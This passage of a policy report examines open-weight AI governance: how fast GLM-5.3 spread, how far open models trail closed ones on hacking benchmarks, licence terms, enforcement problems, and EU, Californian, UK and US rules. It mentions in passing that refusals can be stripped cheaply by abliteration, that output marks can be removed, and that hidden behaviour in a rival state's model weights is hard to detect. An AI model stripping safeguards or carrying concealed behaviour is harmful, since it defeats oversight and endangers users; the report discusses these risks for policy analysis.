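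Others published repackaged versions of the larger model within days of its release. One publisher's GGUF versions had been downloaded 74,544 times by September 2, and a few days later the model card listed 37 quantized versions.

By October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind the download counts, argued that this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but six weeks is a short time.

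### How much time one developer can buy

Closed models usually reach a given level of hacking skill before open ones, so defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally skilled open model. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this reason, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put this head start at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of a closed model from four months earlier.

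The higher figure comes from simulated networks. One contains about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks have no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

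Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. It uses a different index from the other result, so comparing the two doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

One developer's restraint buys much less than the whole lag, because attackers only have to wait for the next open model of similar ability:

time gained = release date of the next comparable model − planned release date of the withheld one

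Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better in CAISI's tests, and its weights were due at the end of July. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.2, open access to that level of capability would have been delayed by about six weeks.

How much time withholding GLM-5.3 would have gained depends on the skill. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, an August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.3 percent in Z.ai's comparison, against 84.5 for GLM-5.3, so withholding it would have gained almost no time. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Kimi K3 32.2, so the gain would have been larger. Z.ai went from 24.4 to 54.4 percent in two months and a rival might be able to repeat that, so two or three months seems a reasonable guess for the time gained.

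A short delay would be more useful if every leading open developer adopted it. Two extra weeks would lengthen a window of 4 to 7 months by 7 to 12 percent, which is worthwhile if the developers spend the time getting flaws fixed. The delay would also do them little harm as long as they all keep to it.

### What the licences forbid

A licence could in principle restrict people after the release. The main model families differ a good deal in what they try to restrict:

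| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | Very large hosting companies need a security review |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's community licence | Bans uses such as weapons, malware and child-abuse material; companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own terms | Bans a list of harmful uses and requires anyone passing the model on to pass on the ban |

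*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4 percent of the 500 top models. Another 17.8 percent had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4 percent were Gemma models, which have a separate policy. A developer can't simply add such rules to Apache 2.0, because that licence already grants broad rights for any purpose and lists everything that people must do when they pass the files on.

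GLM-5.3's licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model for any purpose. However, a company that lets customers run or fine-tune the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Products that merely contain the model are exempt, as are services that pass requests to somebody else's servers.

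Placing a condition on hosting companies makes sense because they can see requests and cut off customers. But the threshold exempts all smaller hosts, including those most likely to tolerate abuse, and the condition doesn't affect people who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes several obstacles to enforcing open model licences. These licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Some legal scholars also argue that a developer can't sue people who received the model from someone else, and that the first recipient has no duty to enforce the terms against them.

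In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's policy forbids military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. In its terms for Gemma 3, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do that to a file on an offline laptop.

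Hubs are better able to act on a licence because they can delete a page. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Its staff publicly justified a takedown by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face at first redacted the request, but after press coverage it restored part of the record and said that the rights holder had asked for the removal. A licence can therefore support a takedown, though this one was more about politics than safety.

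Repackaging a model weakens its licence terms further. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload derivatives. Someone who downloads a converted Llama model from a page that omits Meta's use policy may never learn that the policy exists.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that most private-sector licensees will follow a model's licence terms because a breach could expose them to legal action. A bank is unlikely to build a product that Meta's licence forbids, but a criminal already risking prison for fraud won't be deterred by the prospect of breaching copyright too. Licences therefore mainly influence people who cause little of the misuse.

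### What the law requires of each actor

| Who | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful models | EU AI Act: test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| People who substantially modify a model | EU AI Act: developer's duties for the modification | Same dates |
| Hubs | EU Digital Services Act: accept reports of illegal content and explain removals | In force since February 2024 |
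| Hubs | California's AB 853: don't knowingly offer generators that fail to mark their output | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anyone in the UK | Crime and Policing Act 2026: don't make, hold or supply models made for child-abuse images | Enacted |
| US federal contractors | Don't use Chinese open models in contract work | Proposal |

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere who put a general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.61 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

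6 × 7.61 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about a twelfth of the threshold. Because Qwen also has an open licence, Alibaba is exempt from most of the documentation duties and mainly needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It has until August 2027 to comply because the model came out before the rules took effect.

An open licence does not exempt a model above the threshold. The developer has to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers who can't see how people use their models will find it difficult to report incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open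 model this would stop only new downloads from the developer's own pages.

Someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider", with a developer's duties, if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that is about 2.7 × 10^23 operations. A small business that fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of customer emails uses

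6 × 7.61 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 operations

or about 600,000 times less. Removing a model's refusals by abliteration takes hardly any computation either. The rule therefore spares hobbyists and small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts nearly everyone who strips safeguards on purpose.

Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers of image, video and audio generators to label their output with a hidden mark. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the mark, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, which is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0.

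AB 853 extends the rules to hubs. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly provide a generator that doesn't mark its output. This would give Hugging Face a legal reason to check whether the image generators on its site mark their output, but because the ban covers only what a hub knowingly provides, it also gives hubs some reason not to look too closely. Checking the weights may not be enough, since a model may depend on a separate program to add the mark, and Tse and colleagues note that users can strip or bypass marking built into the weights. The law could make marking the default for honest users, but it can't do much to stop people who want to pass off a fake as real.

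The UK's law on child-abuse images goes further, because it covers users as well as developers and hubs. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model made or adapted to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. General image generators aren't covered merely because somebody could misuse them. The government also added a way for authorised testers to check whether ordinary models can produce this material, since generating it could otherwise be illegal even as a test.

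This offence lets police act before they find any images, and it gives a hub few grounds to dispute a report. People can still keep such a model on a private disk, where it is hard to detect. British courts already punish people for the images themselves. In October 2024 a man in Bolton received an 18-year sentence for offences that included making abuse images from photographs of real children with an AI tool.

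There has been little enforcement of the newer rules so far. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, and California's duty on hubs hasn't taken effect yet.

### Chinese models and foreign law

Most of the leading open developers are in China, which limits what Western regulators can do to them. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek's weights stayed on Hugging Face, and the order didn't cover Italians who ran the model locally, because they weren't sending DeepSeek any data.

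The EU can in principle fine a Chinese developer, but it could collect the money more easily if the developer had offices or customers in Europe. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice in August 2025. Western governments have more direct influence over Hugging Face, an American company with a large office in Paris.

China's government could do more. Its national cybersecurity standards committee has issued non-binding guidance that asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. China's binding rules on software flaws may matter more for releases such as GLM-5.3. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and the government encourages others to report what they find. Foreign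 software makers might reasonably worry about who else can see the flaws that Z.ai keeps confidential, although there is no public evidence that Z.ai has shared them with the state.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. They warn that replacing the models later would take years. Their recommendations are addressed to the government and don't bind any company.

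The strongest argument for restricting Chinese models concerns integrity harm. Hidden behaviour in a model's weights is very hard to find, so a government has good reason to be cautious about using a rival state's software in a power station. The argument about data is weaker, because a model that runs on a contractor's own servers needn't send anything to China.

Limits would also cost users money. On AISI's simulated networks, a long test run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders would also lose useful tools, and *When guardrails go wrong* cites Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in as an example. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamper their open competitors. Lawfare shares some of that suspicion, and cites an Axios source who said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or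 their allies ask the administration to ban open models. A commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell a competing product, though it doesn't make the security concern false.

The chairs' proposal would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because it would restrict only federal contractors, and anyone else, including people who write ransomware, could still download the same files. It would also be hard to apply consistently. An American company might fine-tune Qwen, rename it and sell it as part of a coding assistant. To comply, a contractor would have to trace every model in its software back to the original, which uploaders often fail to declare.
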